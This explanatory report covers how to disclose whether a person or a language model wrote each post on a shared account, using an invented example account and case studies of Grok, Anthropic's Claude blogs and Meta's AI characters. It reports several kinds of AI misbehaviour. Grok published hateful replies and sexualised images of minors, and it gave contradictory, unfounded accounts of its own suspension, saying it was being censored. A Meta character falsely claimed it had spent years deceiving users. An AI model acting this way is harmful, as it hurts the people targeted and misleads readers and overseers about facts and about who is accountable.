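# Disclosing whether a person or an AI wrote each post from a shared account

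## What a mixed account is and what can be disclosed about it

A mixed account is a social-media account that publishes posts from both a language model and people under one name and profile picture. The person or organisation that runs it is the operator. Companies run such accounts to answer customers, and AI developers run them to let people talk to a chatbot publicly. The AI company xAI's Grok account on X has published one apology from staff and another that the model generated. Disclosure here means any label, signature or wording that lets a reader learn where a particular post came from.

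Text from language models is now common enough on social media that readers have reason to wonder whether a person wrote a given post. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reported that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on five platforms between July and October 2026 as AI. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. Detectors make mistakes, and the posts came from the feeds of people who use GPTZero's browser extension, which may not be typical. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in a high figure, since it advertises the extension with a countdown clock driven by "current AI growth rates". Pangram, a competitor with the same commercial interest, got a somewhat lower figure. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) put the share at 13.8% of about a million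 posts, all longer than 50 words, that users of Pangram's extension had scanned. Both companies counted posts rather than accounts, so their figures don't show how many accounts are mixed.

### Three kinds of post and an example account

Some posts on a mixed account are unreviewed model outputs, which go out as soon as the model generates them, without anyone on the staff reading them first. Others are approved drafts, which the model also generates but a person checks before publication. Staff statements are posts that people write on behalf of the operator. The term "model output" covers both unreviewed posts and approved drafts, because a model generated the words in both.

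No agreed threshold separates an approved AI draft from a staff statement. An employee may glance at a draft and post it, or may rewrite it until hardly a phrase survives, and at some point in the rewriting it becomes odd to call the text the model's. In clear cases, the distinction depends on whether the wording came from the model or the employee.

The example from here on is an invented account that publishes 1,000 posts a month. Of these, 960 are unreviewed replies to members of the public who tag the account with a question, 30 are approved drafts, such as routine announcements, and 10 are staff statements, such as an outage notice, a correction or an apology. A reader who assumed that a model had composed every post would be right about 990 of them but wrong about every staff statement. Because those ten posts are also the most likely to appear in a news story as the organisation's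 own position, guessing correctly about most posts is of little use here.

### Four facts in one byline

A name above a text normally lets readers infer several things at once. On a letter to a newspaper, the person who signs has usually chosen the words, decided to send them and accepted the consequences. Four facts make up that bundle:

- who composed the words;
- who prompted them, meaning who asked the model for this text and with what instructions;
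- who approved them for publication;
- who answers for them afterwards.

Long before language models, people wrote words that others approved and answered for. A speechwriter composes a speech, a president approves and delivers it, and the public holds the president to it. Most people know how this works and few feel deceived. On a mixed account, who writes, who approves and who is held responsible vary with the kind of post, while the byline stays the same.

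| Kind of post | Posts a month | Who composed it | Who prompted it | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed reply | 960 | The model | A member of the public, on top of the operator's standing instructions | Nobody, for that post |
| Approved draft | 30 | The model | A member of staff | A member of staff |
| Staff statement | 10 | Staff | Nobody | Staff |

Who prompted a post is the fact that older bylines least needed to state. On the example account, a stranger starts each of the 960 replies and can steer what the reply says. Someone who asks for a poem about the company's failings may get one, and a screenshot of the poem without the request looks like an admission by the company. The operator also shapes the reply by choosing the model and writing its standing instructions, but nobody there decided to publish that particular reply.

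The table has no column for who answers for a post, because the other three facts do not determine it. "Answering" can mean explaining or correcting a post when someone complains, or being legally liable for it. The most important legal term later in this report is "editorial responsibility", which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing a text and is held by a named person or body. An operator could hold it for all 1,000 posts even if its staff composed only ten, so a reader cannot learn whom to complain to from a label about composition, such as "Made with AI".

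All four are facts about how a post came about. Perceived authorship, by contrast, is who readers believe wrote a text, whether or not they are right. An operator can change it with a signature or a label without changing how it produces posts.

### Where a disclosure can sit

An account label is a notice about the whole account, such as "Automated" or a line in the profile to the same effect. The operator has to decide on it only once. On the example account, "Automated" is fair for 960 posts, debatable for the 30 approved drafts and wrong for the 10 staff statements. Wording such as "Some posts here are AI-generated" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell readers which posts those were.

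A post label applies to a single post, and the operator has to decide what it means. If it means that a model wrote the words, it belongs on 990 posts, but if it means that no person checked them, it belongs on 960. The difference is the 30 drafts that a model wrote and a person approved, which two honest operators could label differently. Readers who see AI labels on some posts may also assume that people wrote the unlabelled ones, a tendency called implied authenticity. If the operator forgets to label 50 generated replies, readers who make this assumption will think staff wrote them.

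The smallest unit that can be disclosed is a passage within a post. A staff statement may quote a reply that the model generated, or a person may write an introduction to a model's summary of a long document. Quotation marks or a line such as "The summary below is AI-generated" can show which part the model wrote. This matters mostly for longer texts. Spero found that 23.9% of X's long-form articles registered as fully AI-generated and a further 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, so a yes-or-no label would have fitted nearly a quarter of them badly. In GPTZero's scans of ordinary feeds, Cui put the mixed share at only about 3% of posts. Passage-level disclosure is not possible when a person has edited every sentence of a model's draft, because no boundary remains between their writing and the model's.

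### Bots, cyborgs and the account as the unit

Researchers noticed accounts of this type well before language models could hold a conversation. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, a 2010 conference paper by Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, sorted Twitter accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", meaning either bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots. To count as a cyborg, an account had to show evidence that both a person and a program took part. Companies and websites had registered many of the cyborg accounts as a channel for news and customer service. Automated tools posted most of these accounts' tweets, and employees occasionally stepped in to talk to customers. Cyborgs posted more than either humans or bots.

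The automated posts were cruder then, mostly feeds that tweeted the title of each new headline or blog entry followed by a link, and they looked nothing like an employee's reply to a customer. Twitter also showed the sending tool beneath each tweet, after the word "from". The cyborgs' tweets came from both automatic tools, such as Twitterfeed (31%), and tools that needed a person, such as Twitter's own website (23%). A curious reader could often tell the two kinds of post apart without formal disclosure. When a model writes conversational replies to customers, the difference in form largely disappears.

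Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, built an automatic classifier for the same three categories. They read through account logs until they had 2,000 accounts of each type, then trained the program on features such as the links in an account's tweets, the tools that sent them and the regularity of the gaps between them, since regular gaps suggest a machine. The classifier never confused a human with a bot, but it mistook 3.3% of cyborgs for humans and 5.1% for bots. The researchers attributed part of the problem to the category itself, because a strict policy could treat a cyborg as a bot and a loose one could treat it as a human. Applied to more than 500,000 accounts, the program classed 53.2% as human, 36.2% as cyborg and 10.5% as bot. The data date from late 2009, and most of the sample came from following chains of followers outward from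 a few starting accounts, so the cyborg share is a rough estimate even for that time.

The strict policy has since become a common definition. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) define social bots as accounts "that are totally or partially automated". By that definition, the example account is a bot, and so is a newspaper's account that posts its headlines automatically while an editor answers readers. Cresci and colleagues point out that if one team builds a detector to catch any partial automation, and another tests it after labelling cyborgs as humans because they can reply to a message, the detector will produce many false alarms that only reflect the teams' different definitions. They recommend scoring accounts by degree of automation instead of labelling each one bot or human.

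A score is an improvement for research on accounts, but it does little to help someone reading one post. The example account might score 0.96 or 0.99, depending on how the approved drafts were counted, and the apology from staff would have the same score as the 960 replies. Bot research mostly classifies accounts. Readers of a mixed account already know it is mixed, or could learn that from one line in the profile, but they still can't tell who wrote a given post.

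### Initials and signatures

Early on, people who shared an account with each other signed their posts to show who wrote each one. *The Twitter Book* (O'Reilly and Milstein, 2009), under the heading *Manage multiple staff Twitterers*, recommends listing the staff's names in the profile, adding a background image that pairs each person's name and picture with their initials, and having everyone sign each message with those initials after a punctuation mark. This puts disclosure in both the post and the profile, and readers who don't know the staff need the profile to tell whose initials are on a post.

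Customer-service departments developed the idea further. Southwest Airlines required agents to include their first names in responses on Twitter, a policy that Gao, Rui and Sun studied. In 2017 Twitter moved the signature out of the text. Agents could now appear in a company's private messages under their own name and picture, beginning with T-Mobile's help account, according to BetaNews' *Twitter lets customer support operatives use custom profiles with their direct messages* (2017). Names had first been used to show which employee was writing, but by then they also suggested that the writer was human. Gao, Rui and Sun (2023), in *The Power of Identity Cues in Text-Based Customer Service*, observe that customers who get few such cues may suspect that the agent is not human.

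The best-known signature of this kind was Barack Obama's. When his re-election campaign took over @BarackObama in 2011, a post on the account explained that staff would manage it and that "tweets from the President will be signed '-BO'", NDTV reported. Four years later, PBS described the account as mostly the work of staff, with Obama's initials appearing on rare occasions. Government Technology reported the same practice on the @WhiteHouse account. Only the less frequent author signs, and readers take unsigned posts to be the other's, so the scheme takes little effort when one author rarely posts.

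The phrase "From the President" was less exact than it looked because it could mean that Obama typed the words, dictated them or approved an aide's draft. Readers had only the operator's word for any of these. In May 2015 the White House instead opened a separate account, @POTUS, and said its tweets would come exclusively from the president. The evidence for this was also thin. Government Technology, citing BuzzFeed, noted that the first tweet came from an iPhone that was registered to the president's office and that Obama did not regularly use.

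On the example account, the same scheme would need ten signatures a month, while marking everything a model had composed would need 990 labels. Obama's staff could be told not to type "-BO" and would presumably obey, but a language model can generate those three characters as readily as any others, particularly if a user asks for them. A signature inside the text is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the post, unless the operator's software strips signatures from generated replies. A mark that the platform attaches outside the text, as Twitter did with its agents' names, avoids this problem, though the operator still decides who gets one.

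## The Grok account on X: a staff apology and a generated one

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and @grok is its account on X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag the account in a post, often with a question as short as "Is this true?", and the model's answer appears publicly in the thread a few minutes later. xAI staff have also published statements from the account.

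The generated replies vastly outnumber the staff's posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected a random sample of 452,045 Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and looked up the post that each one answered. Replies came a median of 2.68 minutes after the request, and X displayed them a median of 44 times. About four in five requests were replies in existing threads, so most of the model's answers appear some way below the post that began the conversation. The study analysed 169,137 pairs of request and reply, leaving out pairs in which either post was no longer available, replies from other automated accounts, and threads that the Grok account had started itself. The last exclusion suits a study of how people use a chatbot, but staff statements are most likely to appear in those threads. The study therefore describes the generated replies in detail but doesn't estimate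 how often staff post.

Use of the account grew after that spring. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts that prompted @grok in the last week of August 2025, shortly after xAI opened the feature to everyone on X. Over the three months from mid-August, the account answered about 62% of requests. At that rate it would have published some 4.4 million replies that week, far too many for anyone to read beforehand. If xAI's staff published ten statements a month, as on the example account, they would have written about one post in two million, compared with one in a hundred on the example account.

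### July 2025: an apology from the company

On 4 July 2025 Musk posted that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later the account was publishing antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and in one reply the model called itself "MechaHitler". In an exchange reported by CBS News, the model accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating children's deaths. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with her, the account answered "Adolf Hitler, no question".

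Within hours, the model generated retractions, which were replies like any others and committed nobody to anything. After the Hitler post disappeared, the account called it "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and added that xAI was "refining for accuracy and balance". It also acknowledged several times that it had misidentified the woman, but kept posting antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes later in the same conversation.

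That night a different sort of post appeared on the account. It began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" and said that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Whoever wrote it treated Grok as separate from "we". The timing also suggests that a person was involved. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the bot seemed to have stopped giving text answers in public by Tuesday afternoon, before the notice went up. If the automatic replies were off, somebody presumably published the notice by hand. That person may still have asked a model to draft it, so the timing doesn't show whether staff wrote the notice or approved a generated draft.

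News organisations credited the notice in different ways. CBS News attributed it to xAI. ABC News wrote that "the Grok account posted" it, which is accurate whoever the author was. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) used "xAI said" in its first sentence and "the chatbot's account posted" in its second. The radio station KOST 103.5 named Grok as the author in a story headlined *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its readers would have concluded that the program was apologising for itself, although in all likelihood the apology came from employees.

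xAI apologized in a series of posts late on Friday 11 July on the US west coast, early on Saturday 12 July in the east. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the apology. xAI wrote "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" and traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Staff had run "ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and had found three lines at fault. One told the model to "Reply to the post just like a human", and another told it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI added that it had removed the old code and would publish the new system prompt, the model's standing instructions.

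Reporters had several reasons to treat the apology as the company's own statement. It used the first person plural and referred to "@grok functionality" as an engineer might. It included times and test results that nobody outside xAI was likely to know, and no user's request appeared above it. Engadget credited "the xAI team". In the CNN report *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, Gold wrote "the company" throughout, without explaining how CNN knew who had written the apology. Gánem (2025) was more careful, writing in *xAI Apologizes for Grok's Fueling of Hate Speech* that the apology "seems to be human-written", unlike the profile's usual posts.

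The reporters were very probably right, but some of these clues are weaker than they look. The timing is less useful for the apology than for the earlier notice because, as Gold reported, xAI switched the account's public replies back on as it published the explanation. The word "we" is also unreliable, and an inside technical detail is good evidence of a human author only the first time it appears. Engadget quotes a reply from after the restart, to a user who complained that the company had lobotomised Grok: "we fixed a bug that let deprecated code turn me into an unwitting echo". The reply contains both clues, but it almost certainly came from the model, which by then could have picked up the phrase "deprecated code" from the company's public statement.

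### August 2025: the account on its own suspension

X briefly suspended @grok on Monday 11 August 2025, and users asked the account why. According to Gizmodo (2025), they got at least three contradictory answers. When one user asked whether the suspension had happened at all, the account replied that it was "fully operational and unsuspended on X", The Daily Beast reported. It told others that X had acted after posts in which it accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. A reporter from the news agency AFP also asked, and AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* quotes the model's answer that an update in July had loosened its filters, along with the complaint that "Musk and xAI are censoring me".

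Musk contradicted all this in a short post, saying the suspension "was just a dumb error" and "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to that post, which makes it the nearest thing to an official explanation. The post explains very little, and Musk had an interest in playing the episode down. But he could find out what had happened, and the model couldn't unless someone had put the reason into its instructions or into a post it could search. According to X's help page, Grok can search public posts and the web when it answers, but on the day of the suspension, much of what it could find would have been other people's guesses.

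One of the generated explanations reads like a news report. It stated that "no official statement from X or xAI has been provided" and cited "now-deleted posts" in which "Grok itself claimed" that the Gaza remarks were to blame for the suspension. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quoted it at length as what "the bot said". The quoted passage gives no source for the Gaza explanation except the same model's earlier output.

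It is hard to tell whether staff or the model wrote some of that day's posts. When the account came back, it posted "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!" ("based" is slang for unapologetically outspoken). Later it posted that Grok had climbed from 56th to fifth place in the App Store, and added "Suck it, Google lmao". Neither The Hill nor AFP mentioned a user request prompting these posts. Judging by the clues that worked in July, the lack of a reported request suggests staff, while the "I" suggests the model. An employee may have written in the chatbot's persona or selected something the model had drafted.

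### January 2026: a heartfelt apology on request

In late December 2025, many X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for an edited version, and large numbers asked it to undress women. On 28 December, the account published an image of two girls in sexualised clothing. The model later estimated their ages at 12 to 16.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the posts that followed. A user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The account replied with a letter to the "Dear Community" that expressed deep regret, described "a failure in safeguards" and ended by saying that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Another request, for "a defiant non-apology", produced a letter in the same format. It included the line "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off" and was signed "Unapologetically,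 Grok". Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic *Star Wars* character.

Both letters came from the same account, and neither is better evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. A reporter who treated the heartfelt letter as the company's admission would also have to treat the defiant one as a withdrawal of that admission. Newsweek nevertheless ran the headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", which The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* quotes in its survey of the coverage. The Hill ran a similar headline, *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* went further, reporting that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", although the model had written the letter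 because a user told it to. According to Techdirt, most outlets didn't mention the user's request.

Other headlines from the same days were about different posts, which critics of the coverage tended to confuse with the heartfelt letter. On 1 and 2 January the account replied to users who had complained about the images. One reply called them "isolated cases", and another read "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026), a Reuters story, relied on these replies and did not quote the letter. CNBC also reported that Grok "blamed 'lapses in safeguards'" and was "urgently fixing" the problem.

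The complaint replies misled people more thoroughly than the letter did. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used to Create Sexualised* (2026) attributed the reply about lapses to "the people behind Grok". Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American anti-sexual-violence organisation, told CBS News that "xAI saying" the cases were isolated minimised the harm. The model had generated the word "isolated", and Turkheimer was disputing a position the company had never publicly taken.

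xAI did nothing to clear this up. When Reuters emailed for comment, the reply was "Legacy Media Lies", the company's automatic answer to the press. CTV News, a Canadian broadcaster that carried the Reuters story, asked xAI directly whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the statement about lapses. It got the same three words.

What the account was publishing cast doubt on the claim that a fix was under way. Techdirt cites a *Wired* review that found Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes the following Tuesday. The New York Times (2026), using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. X did not restrict image requests to some paying users until 8 January, and it tightened the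 rules again later.

However, employees may already have been working on the problem. In another CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold wrote that an xAI staff member had told a user on 1 January that the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails. So the reply about urgent fixes may have been partly true, but readers couldn't have known that from the reply itself, because the model would have produced something similar whether or not anyone was working on fixes.

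### Whether the confusion helps the company

The Present Age argues that such headlines let xAI avoid answering for its product. A reader who sees "Grok says" is likely to think that somebody at the company has found the problem and is dealing with it. The company benefits from an apology that no employee made and that nobody can hold it to, while its refusal to comment appears far down the story. The newsletter recommends leading with that refusal, "Legacy Media Lies", because it was what the company had actually told the press.

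The newsletter's claim that no one at xAI had said anything is overstated. Gold found three statements from people in the first days of January. One was the staff member's reply. In another, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's Safety account then promised to remove such material, suspend accounts permanently and work with the police. But these statements support the newsletter's case more than they weaken it. None contains an apology, Musk's put the responsibility on users, and the regret in that week's headlines came entirely from the model.

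It is less clear that the headlines protected xAI. By the time of Gold's report, authorities in India and Malaysia had opened investigations, Britain's media regulator had urgently contacted Musk's companies, and the European Commission was looking into the matter "very seriously". None of them seems to have thought the letter settled anything. Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting, as Techdirt acknowledges. Ordinary readers could plausibly have believed that the company had apologised, but the critics offer no evidence of how many did. Whether xAI is legally responsible for what the model publishes is a separate question, which came before a Hamburg court in *Campact v. xAI*.

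### What readers can learn from the visible request

xAI could reply that no further disclosure is needed because X already provides it. Each generated reply appears beneath the post that prompted it, so anyone who wonders where an apology came from can scroll up and look. For the heartfelt letter this is a good answer. The request asks for an apology in so many words, and the defiant version is in the same thread. Someone reading there would have had to try quite hard to mistake the letter for a corporate statement.

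Few people saw the letter there, though. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. The heartfelt letter no doubt got more, but most people probably heard of it through a news story or a screenshot, where the request was easy to leave out. The journalists who wrote those stories could see the thread, but many didn't mention the request. Gold mentioned it in four words, writing that Grok had acknowledged the images "when prompted by users".

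A user who deletes a request could leave the model's answer looking like a spontaneous announcement, though this is a smaller problem than one might expect. When Mei and colleagues went back after two days, about 15% of the replies in their sample were no longer retrievable. They checked some of the deleted replies by hand and found that in most cases the request was gone too. This suggests that the two usually disappear together, but it doesn't show how many replies remain after their requests are deleted.

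The visible request is least useful for identifying who wrote the reply about lapses. Futurism reported that this reply answered a user who had spent days flagging the problem to Grok. Anyone who scrolled up would have found a complaint, and a company's staff often answer complaints. The staff member whom Gold quotes answered one on 1 January, from another account. The employee wrote of "the team" and of tightening guardrails, while the model wrote of "we" and of fixing lapses. If the employee had used @grok, readers could have distinguished the two replies by little more than the employee's misspelling of "guardrails".

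A post from @grok that appears below a request is therefore a reply, and the model writes nearly all of the account's replies. For a post with nothing above it, readers have only the clues that failed in August. Readers of the thread also could not see the model's standing instructions. According to xAI, three lines of those instructions did much to produce the replies of 8 July.

X has a label for automated accounts, and X's *About automated account labels* says that an account with this label is "not human-run". That would be wrong for the staff statements on @grok, as it would be for those on the example account. It is unclear whether @grok has the label. X's help page on Grok warns that the model "may confidently provide factually incorrect information", but it doesn't mention that staff have also posted from the account. It is also unclear whether staff have permanently moved their statements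 elsewhere. All the human statements that Gold found in January 2026 came from other accounts, which may reflect a new policy or just where those people happened to post.

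## AI bylines with people behind them: Anthropic's blogs and Meta's character accounts

On @grok, people mistook generated replies for statements by the company. Readers can make the opposite mistake when an operator presents a publication as an AI's own work although its staff choose the topics, revise the drafts or decide what to publish. This mistake doesn't lead anyone to trust a person who doesn't exist, but a company that sells a model benefits when readers credit the model with its editors' work. Readers who think a program acted alone also won't think to ask which employee let a bad post through.

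### Claude Explains

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched a blog under Claude's name in the late spring of 2025. The front page, *Claude Explains*, said that "Claude is writing on every topic under the sun" and didn't mention editors. Most of the topics were small programming tasks, such as how to use a particular Python function.

A company spokesperson described the blog differently to the news site TechCrunch, calling it a "demonstration of how human expertise and AI capabilities can work together", in remarks that Futurism quotes. While the blog was still live, Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude’s new blog* said that Claude generated the drafts and that subject experts and editors then added insights, examples and context. By that account, the posts were AI drafts that people had heavily edited and approved. The same article's headline continued "and you'd never guess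 it was written by AI", which credited the model for how the text read after people had edited it.

Individual posts gave more information than the front page. The byline on Anthropic's *Improve code maintainability using Claude* (2025) is "Claude and the Anthropic Team", so anyone who clicked through could see that people had taken part. But readers couldn't tell from the byline what those people did, because it would fit either a post that Claude drafted and an expert rewrote or one that staff wrote around a few of Claude's code samples.

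The bylines also varied for no apparent reason. Anthropic's *How to convert an int to a string in Python* (2025) has the joint byline, while Anthropic's *How to cast data types in Python* (2025) credits "the Anthropic Team" alone. The two posts have the same date, cover related topics and share many headings, and each includes a line about code examples "created using Claude". Claude may have helped to write the first post and supplied only code for the second, as the bylines imply, but the posts are so similar that it is at least as likely that somebody filled in the author field differently.

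Readers couldn't have learned from any byline how carefully the staff checked the drafts, and there are some signs that the staff missed things. The post on casting warns that a list comprehension, a compact kind of Python loop, "can fail silently" when it meets bad data. The next sentence contradicts this by explaining that the program raises an error and the whole operation breaks. Anthropic's *Simplify complex codebases with Claude* (2025) gives the same four sample prompts for each of two products, though it recommends the products for different jobs. Human editors often overlook mistakes like these, and readers can't tell who made them. But the mistakes suggest that "human expertise" meant less on some posts than the spokesperson's description implied.

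Readers complained about the unclear division of labour. One Reddit user, quoted by Futurism, pointed out that blogs "typically aren't written in the third person", but this one's posts tell readers that Claude is ready to help them. Another objected that if a human has to tell the model what to write, "it's not writing its own blog". That is a demanding standard, since newspaper columnists also take commissions, but the objection has some force here because the front page gave the impression that the model was following its own interests. Anthropic later told Futurism that it was exploring ways of "combining user requests for tips and tricks with some marketing goals". User requests and marketing goals therefore probably determined the topics, and the blog's readers had no way of knowing that.

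The blog lasted only a few weeks. According to *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude* (Mousicos, 2025), its address redirected to Anthropic's homepage by 10 June 2025, although more than 24 websites had linked to its posts. Anthropic called the blog a "pilot" and gave no reason for ending it. Neither this article nor Futurism's has evidence that the earlier complaints caused the closure, though Futurism treats it as an embarrassment. The redirect also removed the obvious place to correct a post. Any programmer who had copied faulty code from the blog had only a byline that named a team and no individual.

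### Claude's Corner

Anthropic disclosed much more about its next publication of this kind. It retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026, and afterwards set up a Substack newsletter called Claude's Corner for the model's essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (Anthropic, 2026) says that staff would review each essay and post it by hand. They would not edit the essays and would have "a high bar for vetoing any content". It also says that the model "does not speak on behalf of Anthropic" and that Anthropic does not necessarily endorse the essays' claims. The company planned to publish one essay a week for at least three months.

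The essays are approved drafts, like the example account's routine announcements. But a company that approves an announcement adopts its contents as its own position, while Anthropic's staff only agree to let an essay appear. A label such as "Reviewed by staff" would be true of both, and many readers would take it as an endorsement.

The promise not to edit matters more for the newsletter than it would have for Claude Explains. Editors made the programming posts on Claude Explains more useful, and the only harm was that readers could misjudge how well the model writes. The newsletter came out of what Anthropic calls retirement interviews, in which staff ask a model about its preferences and try to act on the answers, partly because the company is unsure whether its models have moral status. If staff rewrote the essays, nobody could use them as evidence of what the model writes when it chooses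 its own subject.

Staff can still shape a newsletter without changing a word of it. Readers won't know about a vetoed essay unless the company reports it, and Anthropic did not commit to doing so. It also didn't rule out generating several essays and publishing the best, though there is no evidence that it does this. If staff picked one essay in ten, every sentence would still be the model's, but the tone and subjects of the series would depend a good deal on the staff's taste.

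The larger gap is in what readers are told about the prompts. Anthropic wrote that it would try different ones, from "very minimal prompting" to supplying the model with its past entries, the news or updates about the company. That describes the method candidly but doesn't tell readers which prompt produced which essay. Praise for a new Anthropic policy would mean little if staff had put the policy in the prompt and asked for a response, but it would mean more if the model had been free to write about anything. Grok's letters of apology and defiance showed how much a post can depend on a request that readers don't see.

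The story of how the newsletter began lost a similar detail, that Anthropic staff proposed the format. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) reported that the model had used its interview to request an outlet for its essays, and Anthropic's announcement also calls this a "request". But the announcement later explains that the model, when asked about its preferences, said it would like to share its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. "We suggested a blog," Anthropic writes, and the model agreed.

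Anthropic separates its own words from the model's mainly by where it publishes them. The company explained the terms on its website, writing as "we", and the model's essays appear in the newsletter, written as "I". In the first essay, the model introduces itself and describes its selfhood "as an AI". This works as long as staff never need to write in the newsletter. But the announcement sets no format for a correction, an editor's introduction or a notice that the series is ending. Pronouns alone wouldn't settle who wrote these, since "I" and "we" have been poor guides to authorship in posts on @grok. A separate staff byline would solve the problem with little effort.

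Readers who never saw the announcement depend on the newsletter or press coverage to learn the terms. The coverage explained them well. Engadget and The Decoder (2026) both reported that Anthropic would review the essays without editing them. The Decoder, which was critical of the project, also mentioned the high bar for vetoes.

### Meta's character accounts

In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started testing AI characters that had profiles with biographies, pictures and posts, and that could exchange messages with users. In late December 2024 Connor Hayes, a vice president for generative AI at Meta, told the Financial Times that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". 404 Media explained that users went looking for these accounts and found the 2023 characters, which many mistook for the new product. Morrow (2025) reports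 in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* that within days people were sharing the characters' clumsy images and strange conversations, and Meta deleted the profiles.

The best known was Liv, whose profile described the character as a "proud black queer Momma". A screenshot in PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) shows that the account had 1,390 followers and a biography that included the words "AI managed by Meta". Meta's spokesperson Liz Sweeney then said of the accounts, "These were managed by humans". The A.V. Club's *Meta says the crappy AI bots going viral this week* and the Indian outlet BOOM both quote the statement. Sweeney said Meta deleted the accounts because a bug had prevented people from blocking the characters.

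The label and the statement are compatible, because Meta's employees are humans and an AI that they manage is an "AI managed by Meta". But most people who read the label would probably imagine software running the profile, with Meta somewhere in the background, while the statement suggests that employees were typing the posts. Neither makes clear who wrote them. Staff may have written Liv's captions and generated only the pictures, or chosen from a batch of generated posts, or done little more than press "publish". Meta also had a reason to stress the human role that week, since it helped to distance an embarrassing old test from the characters that Hayes had just been promoting.

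"Managed by humans" probably doesn't describe the characters' private messages accurately. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported that the profiles had stopped posting by the time of the uproar, but users could still chat with them until 3 January 2025. Presumably a model wrote the replies on the spot, and no employee read them first. If people did prepare the posts, a single label had to cover both supervised posts and unsupervised chat on each profile.

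Some users asked the characters who was behind them. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv about its creators, the bot answered that none of them were Black. Another character, "Grandpa Brian", told CNN (2025) that it had been on Instagram since 2020 and had spent two years deceiving "unsuspecting users". Meta dates the test to 2023, so Brian's history was probably invented, and CNN called the character "hardly a reliable narrator". CNN asked Meta whether Brian's story was credible, and Sweeney didn't respond. Liv's answer about its creators may be right, but it is no better as evidence. Apart from the characters' unreliable answers, people who wanted to know how the accounts worked had one short sentence from the company.

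### A notice that covers all four facts

For each publication, the table gives the best available answer on the four facts and shows what readers could find out without following the news. Meta's characters have two rows because their posts and chats differed.

| Publication | Composed | Prompted | Approved | Answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Explains | Claude, then staff editors. The front page named only Claude; some posts named both | Probably staff, using customers' requests. The blog didn't explain this | Staff. The blog didn't mention a review | A spokesperson, to reporters. Bylines named only a team |
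| Claude's Corner | Claude Opus 3, as Anthropic announced | Staff. Anthropic described the methods but promised no prompt for each essay | Staff, without endorsing the content, as Anthropic announced | Anthropic posts the essays but names nobody to answer for them |
| Meta characters' posts | Unclear. The label said "AI" | Unclear | Probably staff. The label said "managed by Meta" | Meta, by implication from the label |
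| Meta characters' chats | A model, under the same label | The user, who could see the request | Presumably nobody | Meta, though it left CNN's questions unanswered |

Meta's four-word label did one thing better than either of Anthropic's publications: it put the name of the company in charge next to the initials "AI". It failed on composition, where Claude's Corner is clearest. An operator that wants to state all four facts about an approved draft can do so in 23 words, with "Acme" standing for its own name:

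> An AI model wrote this post at our press office's request. A press officer checked and approved it. Acme is responsible for it.

The law may not require as much, since the EU exempts some reviewed text from labelling if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. At 127 characters, the notice would also take up nearly half of a standard 280-character post on X, so an operator might put it in a reply directly below. Staff on the example account would need it 30 times a month.

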